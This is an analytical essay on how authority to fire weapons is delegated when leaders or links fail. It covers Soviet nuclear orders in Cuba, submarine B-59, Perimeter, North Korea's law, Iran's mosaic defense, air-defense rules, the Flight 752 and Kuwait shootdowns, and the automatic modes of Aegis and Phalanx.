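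At 23:30 that night, Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, told Pliyev, code-named Pavlov, to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except General Statsenko's weapons and "all Beloborodov's cargo". Statsenko commanded the long-range missiles and Beloborodov looked after the nuclear warheads, so the order barred Pliyev from using any nuclear weapon on the island and ended any oral permission he may have had.

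According to Kramer, Pliyev cabled Moscow on 26 October that he had decided to move warheads closer to their missiles. He asked Moscow to approve the move and to let him have tactical missiles prepared for launch if American troops invaded. Moscow refused both requests at once. The next day, Malinovsky cabled him that "we categorically confirm" the ban on using nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow, and asked him to acknowledge receipt.

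The Archive's editors read this ban as indirect evidence that commanders in Cuba had believed they could use the weapons. They may be right, but Malinovsky wrote that he was confirming a prohibition, and he was answering a numbered message, quite possibly Pliyev's request. He would have had good reason to send such a telegram whatever he had told his generals in the summer. Pliyev's request is also inconclusive, because by 26 October he had already received the 22 October restriction.

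The editors go further and conclude that Soviet troops would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo against an American landing, but there are reasons to doubt this. Pliyev's men kept the warheads apart from the missiles, and he would have needed help from troops all along the chain of command to break a direct order. Khrushchev told his colleagues on 28 October that they had issued an order to strike back if attacked, but the notes in the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) do not specify the weapons. Still, Pliyev plainly wanted more freedom, and an invasion might have cut his link to Moscow while killing his soldiers. The ban held for the rest of the crisis, but no American attack tested it.

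Pliyev's forces did break a lesser rule on 27 October, when they shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane. According to Kramer, their rules allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft. At the most dangerous point of the crisis, Khrushchev and most of his colleagues wrongly believed that Fidel Castro had ordered the Soviet troops to shoot.

US intelligence never found any of the nuclear warheads in Cuba, and American planners discounted the possibility that tactical ones were there. The tactical weapons therefore did nothing to deter an invasion, though they might have destroyed the invading force.

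Kramer argues that the Cuban missile crisis strengthened Moscow's preference for central control. Khrushchev had at first seriously considered giving Castro command of the Soviet forces in Cuba, including the Luna missiles and Il-28 bombers. By the time of the crisis, the Soviet Union was already supplying its East European allies with nuclear-capable missiles and aircraft, but in the years that followed it kept exclusive control of the warheads.

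### Submarine B-59

Four diesel submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each with 21 conventional torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo. According to *About participation of submarines* (1962), a report by the USSR Northern Fleet Headquarters, American jamming delayed orders from Moscow by several hours to a full day. By 27 October American ships and aircraft had surrounded one of the submarines, B-59. Its batteries were nearly flat, and the Americans were setting off explosive charges to make it surface. The charges sounded like an attack to the men inside.

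The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had some authority to fire without asking. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard, and 35 years later he quoted the captain's written instructions in a conference talk. According to *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997), a captain could use conventional weapons on an order from the head of the navy or "in case of an armed attack" on the submarine. The sentence he quoted gives no rule for the nuclear torpedo. Peace News repeats a popular version of the story in which Savitsky could fire it only if two other officers agreed. That version goes back to Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept group aboard, but in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov describes Savitsky consulting the two men and mentions no rule requiring it.

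The accounts also differ on when the danger arose and how far it went. The National Security Archive (2022) compares several of them, including an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines.

| Account | Where it happened | What Savitsky did | Why he did not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Under water, after about four hours of pursuit | Sent for the torpedo officer and ordered the nuclear torpedo readied | He mastered his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
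| Ketov | On the surface, amid searchlights and gunfire | Ordered an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo readied | A signaling officer was blocking the stairway, and Arkhipov called him back |
| Arkhipov | On the surface | Gave no order, because the lights had blinded him | His sight returned and he saw that the aircraft was firing past the submarine |

All three accounts have weaknesses. Ketov was not on B-59 and gave his interview almost fifty years later. Orlov was aboard but did not see what happened on the conning tower. Arkhipov did see it, but he was defending the navy against a newspaper article he considered a smear, and he never mentioned that B-59 had a nuclear torpedo. The navigator and the officer in charge of one of the torpedo units later supported the story that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but neither had been on the tower. The 1962 report does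 not mention any such order, but the Archive thinks the submarine commanders who drafted it meant to keep the matter secret.

Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo. It is less clear whether the order reached the officer who would have carried it out. In Orlov's account that officer was standing in front of the captain, but in Ketov's he never heard of the order.

Arkhipov also said that if Savitsky had dived by instinct at the first burst of gunfire, nobody below would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or around it. A captain who dives also loses sight of the enemy. According to Ketov, a narrow stairway and a senior colleague who happened to be aboard kept Savitsky on the surface, and neither was part of a system of safeguards.

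### Perimeter

Strict central control left the Soviet Union with another problem, because American missiles might destroy Moscow before anyone there could order retaliation. Its answer was Perimeter, a command system that went on duty in 1985 and that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who drew on Yarynich's knowledge in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. In their accounts it was supposed to work roughly as follows:

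1. In a crisis, the top leadership or the General Staff switched the system on, which gave permission in advance.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff were still working. As long as they were, it waited.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
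5. The officers launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew across the country.

Under this design, neither a cut cable alone nor a nuclear accident while Moscow was still in contact could have set off Perimeter. The leadership also had to have switched the system on beforehand, having judged the situation dangerous enough.

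The main dispute is over the fourth step. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version with no crew, but that the leadership rejected it. Former Soviet officials interviewed by American researchers in the early 1990s disagreed on this, and some described a system that could launch on sensor readings alone. Bruce Blair, who brought Perimeter to wide attention in 1993, believed it had a crew.

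Even with a crew, it is unclear how free the officers were to refuse. They would have been sealed underground after years of training for this one task, with no superior to ask and no information except what the system gave them. They might still have held back. A human at the last step is a safeguard only if that person can get information beyond the sensor data or is willing to doubt that data.

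Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to prevent a hasty war. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning of incoming missiles could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. This is a good argument for any predelegation that takes effect only after an attack, but it depends on the leader trusting the system. The Soviet Union also gave up any deterrent benefit by keeping Perimeter secret from the United States. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service. How Russia has configured it since then is not public.

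### North Korea puts it in a law

North Korea made its arrangement public in a law on nuclear policy, which its parliament adopted in September 2022. The law gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, sole command of the nuclear forces. The same article requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command and control system. The strike would follow a plan decided in advance, and its targets would include the origin of the attack and the enemy's command.

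North Korea's law sets a much lower trigger than the Soviet arrangements did. The Soviet draft for Cuba required lost contact, and Perimeter required both lost contact and nuclear explosions. The North Korean law requires only that an attack, which can be conventional, endanger the command system, so the condition could be met while Kim is still alive and able to give orders. Another article allows nuclear use when an attack on the leadership appears imminent.

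"Automatically" could refer to a machine like Perimeter, or to standing orders for officers who would otherwise wait for Kim. The law does not specify who would judge that the command system was in danger, or how. The vagueness may be deliberate. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war, and the clause warns that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear response. The warning's effect depends more on whether Seoul and Washington believe it than on whether the mechanism exists. In 2023 North Korea also wrote its nuclear policy into the constitution, which made it harder to present the law as a bargaining position.

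A limited strike, such as one on an air-defense headquarters that also handles nuclear communications, could meet the condition even if no one meant to attack the nuclear forces.

### Iran after 28 February 2026

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it is the only case here in which leaders died and their forces had to fight on. US and Israeli air strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. According to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*, the defense minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps died the same day. The Revolutionary Guard is separate from Iran's regular army and has its own navy, air force and missiles.

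Iran had prepared for this since the mid-2000s under a doctrine called mosaic defense, which divided the Revolutionary Guard into 31 commands that could each fight alone. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026) describes each unit as having its own intelligence, weapons stocks and command system. The commands could also call on the Basij, a volunteer militia. Carvalho and Rego's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) points out that Iran designed the full scheme to defeat a land invasion, with local units ambushing enemy troops and cutting their supply lines. A provincial commander facing invading troops needs few instructions about whom to shoot, but one firing drones and missiles at other countries needs more, because a mistake can bring a new enemy into the war.

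On 1 March, Iranian units may have attacked under authority given in advance. Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, according to The Jerusalem Post. One struck housing for foreign workers and injured one person, and debris from another fell near fuel tanks. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera the same day that the attack "was not our choice". He said the units were independent and somewhat isolated, and were acting on "general instructions" they had received in advance.

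There are reasons to believe him. The strikes had killed several of the people who would normally have given the orders. Iran also had little to gain from attacking Oman, whose foreign minister had met American envoys shortly before indirect US-Iranian talks.

But Araghchi also had an obvious reason to disown the attack, and his remarks do not fit together well. The Week's *Has Iran's elite force split up?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. If that message got through, the units were not so isolated. Also on 1 March, he wrote on X that decentralized mosaic defense let Iran decide when and how the war would end. He was offering Oman an excuse based on the same dispersal that he described to Iran's enemies as a strength.

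Araghchi's other explanations relied less on the claim that control had been lost. In remarks reported by The Jerusalem Post, he denied that Iran had attacked civilian targets in neighboring countries, allowed for "collateral consequences", and said Iran had to strike American bases in the region because it could not reach the United States. The New Arab's *Iran's Araghchi denies attacks on Gulf civilian sites, offers investigation* reports a similar defense. In these statements, he presented the wider campaign as policy. The public evidence does not show who ordered the drones to Duqm or what the "general instructions" allowed.

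### Whether the fire continued, and who could stop it

The Soufan Center found on 9 March 2026 that Iran was still striking, though at a lower tempo than in the first days, and credited decentralization for the continued attacks. Carvalho and Rego reach the same conclusion by comparing this war with the twelve-day war of June 2025, when Israel also killed senior commanders. Iranian salvos in 2025 became smaller and less coordinated as the fighting went on. In 2026, Iran kept attacking several countries despite heavier leadership losses.

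This is an inference from results, and other causes could explain part of it. The 31 commands already existed in June 2025, so having them was not enough. Carvalho and Rego suggest that the American military build-up before the 2026 war gave Iran time to plan its responses, which it did not have before the surprise attack of 2025. From outside, such preparation can look much like local initiative. They also describe coordinated fire across several fronts, which would be hard for truly isolated units to achieve. A lower tempo might also result from destroyed launchers, confused commanders, or a decision to save missiles.

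New leaders took over fairly quickly. An August 2026 update from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, traces the succession:

| Post | Before the war | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme leader | Ali Khamenei | Mojtaba Khamenei, his son, from 8 March |
| Commander of the Revolutionary Guard | Mohammad Pakpour | Ahmad Vahidi, in practice from 28 February |
| Chief of the Armed Forces General Staff | Abdol Rahim Mousavi | Ali Abdollahi Aliabadi, from March |

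It is unclear how much control Mojtaba Khamenei himself had. The Irish Times' *‘Everything was wrecked’* (2026) reported in July that Araghchi had still not met him. The Institute could not confirm that he made the senior appointments Iran announced in his name on 10 August.

The evidence on restraint suggests a dispute among Iran's leaders more than a loss of contact with its units. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in the spring, which would have been of little use to either side if Tehran could not relay an order to stop. In April, according to opposition media cited by the Institute, President Masoud Pezeshkian accused Vahidi and Aliabadi of "unilaterally" escalating strikes on Gulf states. Opposition outlets have their own motives, but if the report is right, the generals were directing the strikes and the elected president could not restrain them.

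Iran also seems to have found dispersed command inadequate, although it helped the country survive the loss of its leaders. The Institute cites a *New York Times* report from late March that the killing of commanders had made it harder to coordinate retaliation. In August Mojtaba Khamenei moved to strengthen central command again, ordering the completion of a merger between the General Staff and the headquarters that runs wartime operations. The Institute thinks the purpose was to speed up decisions and improve coordination between the Revolutionary Guard and the regular army.

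### Permission that outlives the leader

Iran provides the best evidence that dispersing authority can keep a force fighting after its leaders die, but much less evidence that the force will fight as those leaders would have wished. In Cuba, Moscow kept control of the nuclear weapons because its telegrams arrived. The draft order of September was meant for a situation in which they did not, and Pliyev would then have had to guess what Khrushchev wanted from a few lines of text. Savitsky was in a similar situation for a few hours, with poor communications and explosions around him, and he guessed that a war had begun.

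A government can reduce the guesswork by requiring more evidence before the authority takes effect, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. But an attacker might prevent any added condition from being met, for example by leaving a communications link working. North Korea's low threshold avoids this problem but makes firing by mistake much more likely.

Araghchi's explanation also leaves open who is responsible when such a unit hits the wrong country. Oman had no way to check whether the drones came from a confused local commander or a deliberate order. Even if Araghchi was telling the truth, Iran's leaders had either decided beforehand what those units could fire at without asking or failed to decide.

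## When may an air-defense unit fire without asking?

An air-defense crew's standing permission to fire depends on its weapons control status. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual for all the US services, defines three:

- **Weapons free:** the crew may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** the crew may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
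- **Weapons hold:** the crew may fire only in self-defense or on an order from the proper higher authority.

The area air defense commander sets the status for the whole force and can delegate that power. Each status applies to a particular area and period, and it can vary with altitude. A commander might make the airspace over key government buildings weapons free while keeping the surrounding airspace weapons tight. Different weapons can be under different statuses at once, and the rule for ballistic missiles may differ from the rule for aircraft.

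American forces generally pass on the status by voice or text chat rather than over the data link that carries radar tracks, so a crew could have current radar tracks while following an outdated rule about what it may shoot at.

Even under weapons free, a crew may have to ask before firing, depending on the mode of control. A battery under centralized control must request permission for each target, while one under decentralized control fires on its own within the rules, and a higher headquarters watches and steps in if necessary. Who can approve a shot also depends on the target. In the manual's example, the smallest short-range units can decide to engage cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries can engage ballistic missiles, but the decision to shoot at an aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone more senior. Missiles leave less time to ask, and they have nobody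 aboard, so a mistake is less likely to kill a friendly crew.

Rules of engagement can narrow the permission further, for example by forbidding shots at targets beyond visual range or across a border. Under every status, a unit may fire in self-defense, which covers responding to "demonstrated hostile intent" as well as an actual attack. The manual extends self-defense to protecting other US forces nearby.

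### One aircraft under three rules

Suppose an aircraft is flying toward a fuel depot. It does not answer an IFF query, nobody can reach it by radio, and it is too far away to see. It could be an enemy bomber, a friendly jet with battle damage or an airliner off its route.

Under weapons free, the crew may shoot down an unidentified aircraft approaching the depot because nobody has shown that it is friendly. This protects the depot, but the crew may kill pilots from its own side or airline passengers. Under weapons tight, the crew must wait for evidence that the aircraft is hostile. The delay gives a friendly pilot time to fix the radio or turn away, but it could also let an enemy reach the depot. Under weapons hold, the crew may not fire even at an identified enemy bomber unless the bomber attacks or someone orders the shot. That could make sense when many friendly aircraft are nearby, or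 when leaders would rather lose the depot than start a war.

The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. If p is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, firing does less expected harm when

p > F / (F + A)

where F is the harm from shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft and A is the harm from letting an attacker through. If killing the friendly crew would be four times as bad as losing the depot, the crew should be more than 80 percent sure. If the attacker might carry a nuclear bomb that would do 99 times as much harm as the mistaken shot, 1 percent is enough. Nobody calculates this in a missile battery, but weapons free is roughly a low threshold and weapons tight a high one.

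The difference between free and tight also depends on what counts as hostile. Positive identification relies on evidence about the aircraft itself, such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting or its point of origin. Procedural identification relies on behavior, so a crew may assume that an aircraft following the airspace rules is friendly, and that one breaking them is hostile if nobody has positively identified it. If the aircraft in the example counts as hostile just for being off route, a crew under weapons tight can shoot it down almost as easily as a crew under weapons free.

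The manual leaves this trade-off to commanders. In a heavy attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, especially one that might involve weapons of mass destruction, they may accept less certain identification and more friendly fire to keep even one attacker from getting through.

### Return corridors and lost contact

Commanders can also reduce the number of aircraft whose identity is in doubt. An airspace control order lists, for all the services, the routes and zones in use during a fixed period. It can include minimum-risk routes, the corridors that friendly aircraft use to pass through their own defenses. The wider airspace plan covers where pilots switch IFF on and off, where fighters check that no enemy is following a returning formation, and how to bring home aircraft that cannot identify themselves.

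An invented example shows why a return corridor helps. Suppose 1,000 aircraft approach a defended area, 960 of them friendly and 40 hostile. If 5 percent of the friendly aircraft and all of the hostile ones fail to answer IFF, 88 aircraft are silent, and 48 of those, or 55 percent, are friendly. If three-quarters of the silent friendly aircraft keep to the corridor and no hostile ones do, 12 silent friendly aircraft and 40 hostile ones remain outside it, and the friendly share there falls to 23 percent.

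The real benefit is probably smaller, because damage that knocks out a transponder may also force a pilot to take the shortest way home, and an enemy who learns the route can fly it. Corridors also do little for gunners who aim by eye, since they often cannot see where a corridor begins. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore advise routing friendly aircraft outside these gunners' range where possible. Small drones are even harder to identify, because many friendly ones carry no IFF and look just like the enemy's.

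Commanders often keep fighters and ground-based missiles in separate zones so that each can treat the other's airspace as off limits. They can also put both in a joint zone, but according to the manual, this is appropriate only when commanders have great confidence in the shared radar picture and in their control of friendly fighters.

A battery that loses voice, data link and chat contact with its headquarters switches to what the manual calls autonomous operations. The term refers to the unit acting without its headquarters, not to autonomous machines. The unit's commander takes full responsibility for engaging hostile targets but must still follow the existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and earlier orders. Losing contact therefore changes who decides to fire, but not what the battery may fire at. Under Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, by contrast, being unable to reach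 the president was one of the conditions for a commander's authority to take effect.

This rule is sensible, but a battery still becomes more dangerous when it is cut off, because nobody can tell it about friendly aircraft that its own radar cannot identify, or that the weapons control status has changed from free to tight.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 a crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counterattack, the Guard had placed mobile missile launchers near Tehran's international airport and put them on the highest alert, but the airport stayed open.

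Iran's accident investigation board published its final report in March 2021. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) tested that account against public evidence and classified intelligence. Canada was hardly neutral, having lost 55 citizens and being about to seek reparations, but its team found no reason to doubt the times that Iran gave for these events:

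| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:55 | Flight 752 gets clearance to start its engines, after a request to the military |
| 06:12 | The aircraft takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the aircraft and begins to assess it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | According to Iran, the operator tries to report the target, but the message does not reach the coordination center |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires a missile |
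| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

Iran says the launcher's radar was misaligned by 105 degrees because the crew had moved the launcher 100 meters at 04:54. The Canadian team thought a misalignment was likely but questioned Iran's explanation, since such a short move should not normally affect the radar's alignment. An earlier Iranian report, which DW covered in July 2020, put the error at 107 degrees. With either error, an object to the southeast, at a bearing of 135 degrees, would have appeared in the southwest, at about 240 degrees. An airliner climbing out of Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be coming from the direction of Iraq, and the operator mistook it for a cruise missile.

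The misalignment should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or climb. A careful operator might have noticed that the supposed cruise missile was climbing like an airliner, although the Canadian team did not know how precisely the launcher displayed altitude.

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said the operator had "10 seconds to decide". By Iran's own timeline, the operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after trying to report it, then fired a second missile 30 seconds later. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the decision. Forty-three seconds is very little time, but it was long enough for the operator to try calling again.

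According to Iran, the operator needed the coordination center's approval and fired without it. The Government of Canada found nothing to contradict this. Its team thought Iran had probably lowered the rank at which an officer could approve a shot, but very probably not as far down as the operator. So the crew had no standing permission to fire at this target, and the operator seems to have taken the lack of a reply as permission.

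The team could not confirm that the operator had tried to report the target. It found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded network or overloaded staff was more likely. Under the American rule, one unanswered message would not count as lost contact. A crew that needs approval to fire also needs to know what to do when nobody answers, and Iran has not explained what backup its crews had for a failed link.

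Iran and Canada disagree about whether someone should have noticed the misaligned radar sooner. Iran says the launcher was on standby until 06:07. If so, flight 752 was the first departure it could have tracked after the reported move, since the previous airliner had left at 05:39. The Canadian team found it hard to believe that a crew on the highest alert had left its launcher on standby for more than an hour. If the radar was on during that time, at least four earlier departures would probably also have appeared to come from the southwest, and the unit's superiors very probably missed several chances to find the error. I find the Canadian version more plausible, but Iran has not released the launcher's recordings, which could settle the question.

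Other safeguards were just as weak. Iran's only measure to protect flights leaving this airport was military approval of each departure. The military's coordination center had the request for flight 752 about 18 minutes before takeoff, but no public evidence shows that anyone told the missile crew. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian-made launchers of this type may send IFF queries in a different frequency band from the one civilian transponders use, and the Canadian team could not establish whether this launcher had IFF.

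Iran had rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner leaving Tehran as low. After the shootdown, its military repeated the assessment, including the chain of errors that had led to the missile launch, and again concluded that it had been safe for the flight to depart.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

Shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026 (still 1 March in Washington), three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

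Later reports pointed to a fighter, not the ground-launched missiles that "air defenses" suggests. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* quotes the Wall Street Journal, which cited three people familiar with initial reports who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. According to Air Data News, the pilot may have fired three missiles, one at each aircraft. Kuwaiti F/A-18s were flying to defend against drones at the time, and the damage visible on one F-15 fits a shot from behind.

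This account is plausible but unconfirmed. Jennings (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, noted that neither government had said which Kuwaiti unit fired, or where. Janes, a defense publisher, called the single-fighter account uncorroborated. It also reported that Iranian pilots, who had an obvious interest in taking credit, claimed their low-level raid on an American camp in Kuwait had caused the confusion.

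Neither government appears to have published final findings. On 6 December, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses simply to Kuwaiti air defenses. The public accounts do not disclose the Kuwaiti weapons control status, what the pilot knew about American flights, or whether anyone approved the shots, so we cannot tell whether the pilot broke a rule or followed a bad one.

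If one pilot did shoot down all three, a single wrong identification may have been enough. American doctrine includes "formation assessment", in which a crew applies the identity of one aircraft to others flying with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as "guilt by association" and warn that it raises the risk of friendly fire. There is no public evidence that Kuwait used this method, but a pilot who mistook one F-15 for an Iranian jet would have had little reason to think the other two were American.

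The US military made a similar mistake without any ally involved. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected. A preliminary military assessment blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The Pentagon announced that it would use that phrase instead of "friendly fire". The new term is a euphemism, but it describes the mistake more precisely.

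### When the crew has no doubt

The crews in the Tehran, Kuwait and Hormuz incidents faced a real enemy. Iran was expecting an American attack, Kuwait was under Iranian attack, and the F-16 at Hormuz went down after Iranian drones and missiles had threatened ships and American forces. A crew in that position has good reason to think the next unknown aircraft is hostile, but more friendly aircraft are also likely to be flying. Misidentification also played a part when American Patriot batteries shot down allied jets in 2003 and when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy fighter in 2024.

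Stricter firing rules give little protection when a crew has misidentified a target and is sure it is right. Suppose the operator in Tehran had been under American rules, with authority to engage cruise missiles. Weapons free would have allowed the shot, and so would weapons tight, because the operator had classified the target as hostile. Even weapons hold might have allowed it as self-defense, since attackers usually try to destroy air-defense launchers first.

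Iran's approval requirement was stricter than weapons tight, and it could have saved the airliner if the message had got through. But the coordination center would also have needed information that did not come from the misaligned radar, such as the airport's departure list or another battery's track. An officer who knew only what the operator reported would have heard that a cruise missile was coming from Iraq, and might well have approved the shot.

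## How do Aegis and close-in guns fire on their own, and who can stop them?

Near Tehran in 2020, a person chose the target and fired both missiles, but on many warships a computer can do this. Aegis, the combat system on more than eighty American warships, can pick out a threat, assign a missile to it and launch without anyone approving the shot. Phalanx, a close-in weapon system with a rapid-fire gun, can also pick out an incoming missile and shoot at it without approval in the last mile or so before it hits. Crews can keep both systems from firing, and do so for most of their time at sea.

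### From radar contact to launch

The US Navy first deployed Aegis in 1983, aboard the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, describes how the system compresses the path from detection to firing into seconds. The steps are roughly these:

1. The radar sends out beams in all directions and detects an object.
2. A computer called Command and Decision combines readings from several sensors into a track, a running record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude.
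3. The computer and the operators label the track as friendly, unknown or hostile, using its IFF reply and its behavior.
4. The computer ranks the tracks by danger, which depends largely on how soon each could reach the ship.
5. A second computer works out where an interceptor could meet the target, and the crew or the system assigns a weapon.
6. A person fires, or the system does.

The Aegis radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper (Montgomery, 2019). Identifying them is much harder, and in 1988 people still had to judge what type of aircraft they were tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do this.

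How much people do after identification depends on the setting. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, describes four:

| Setting | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Work through the engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Decide and fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of it | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets its criteria | Nothing, except to stop it |

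Auto SM is semi-automatic in the sense used here, despite its name, and only Auto-Special is automatic. A captain can use different settings for different threats at the same time, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles.

### One rule, a missile and an airliner

A captain applies these settings through doctrine statements. These rules define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions, according to *Fire Control Systems*, an undated navy training text. According to Montgomery, the conditions can include a track's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, IFF reply, identity in the system and how close it will pass to the ship.

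The navy keeps its real rules secret, but a made-up rule might read: "Fire without further approval at any air track that is within 30 km, lies between north and east of the ship, is below 100 m, is faster than 250 m/s, will pass within 2 km of the ship, and gives no friendly or civilian IFF reply."

The table applies this rule to an invented sea-skimming missile and to Iran Air flight 655, using the figures the cruiser USS Vincennes recorded at about the moment it fired on the airliner in 1988.

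| Condition | Missile | Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 km | 25 km: yes | 19 km: yes |
| Between north and east | 40 degrees: yes | 10 degrees: yes |
| Below 100 m | 10 m: yes | 3,950 m: no |
| Faster than 250 m/s | 300 m/s: yes | 198 m/s: no |
| Will pass within 2 km | Heading for the ship: yes | Roughly 7 km, ignoring the ship's own movement: no |
| No friendly or civilian reply | Silent: yes | Replying: no |

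A track must meet every condition before Aegis fires, so the airliner would be safe even if its transponder failed. A damaged friendly jet coming home low, fast and silent toward the ship could meet them all, and Aegis would fire on it. A missile diving from high altitude would fail the altitude test, so the captain would need a second rule for it.

Each added rule can overlap with the others. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, so 20 rules make 190 pairs. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the navy's Aegis training center when Scharre visited it, said crews test how their rules overlap. But Montgomery found in interviews that operators distrusted the automatic setting partly because they did not understand how the rules interacted. They also knew that coastlines and unsettled air can make the radar show false objects or miss real ones.

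### The captain and the key

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can pass this authority to the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting during a watch, but only in written orders. This sub-delegation goes only one step down, to an experienced officer on the same ship.

Months before a deployment, officers and senior sailors draft rules for the threats they expect, and the captain approves them. They group some of the rules into packages that the captain can activate with one button during a saturation attack, when there are more incoming weapons than the crew can handle individually. When the ship reaches its patrol area, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether ordinary traffic would trigger a rule. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no rule active, as long as the rules were ready.

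The Fire Inhibit Switch physically prevents a launch. Unless a key is inserted and turned to green, no voltage can reach the missiles. In a simulation Scharre watched, the crew kept the key at red even after activating Auto-Special. No missile could fire until the tactical action officer turned the key, and he turned it back after the launch. In another run, Galluch ordered the crew to abort after an automatic launch. They pushed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile destroyed itself in flight.

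In the same demonstration, a manual launch took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds.

Montgomery concludes that this deliberate human break turns Aegis back into a system that needs approval to fire, which is true only while the key is at red. Once an officer turns it to green with Auto-Special active, the system may fire at every track that meets the rules until someone turns it back. The officer has approved a period of firing rather than each target. Scharre saw a calm drill with one known threat, but in a saturation attack a crew would probably have to leave the key at green, because turning it for each missile would lose much of the time that Auto-Special saves.

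Other navy procedures also require a person to act before a weapon on an automatic setting can fire. *Weapon Posture 1*, a navy training slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a state in which the fire-control system may track and engage automatically at the command's discretion. According to its notes, no weapon can fire from this posture until an operator takes further steps.

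These safeguards can leave a ship undefended. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The key is off, supersonic missiles arrive less than five seconds after the alarm, and the ship is lost. The warning-time calculation near the start of this account also leaves a captain no time to decide against a missile that fast, though a fictional attack can't show how likely such a loss is. Keeping the key at red in peacetime means accepting that risk to avoid shooting down an aircraft by mistake.

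Patriot crews in 2003 chose among modes designers had written years before, while an Aegis captain approves rules for a particular deployment. Scharre attributes much of Aegis's later safety record to this difference and to constant practice at sea. He concedes that a crew testing its rules against peacetime traffic cannot learn how they will work in a war.

### The gun that covers the last mile

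Phalanx combines a six-barreled 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars on a single mount. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, another navy training text, calls it essentially a stand-alone weapon, which means it can keep working if the ship's main systems fail. In automatic mode it repeats this cycle:

1. The search radar scans for objects approaching the ship.
2. The tracking radar locks on to one and measures its range, speed and direction.
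3. The computer tests whether the object is closing, whether it could hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits.
4. If it passes all three tests, the gun fires 50 to 75 rounds a second, depending on the version.
5. The radar follows the rounds as well as the target, and the computer adjusts the aim to bring them together.
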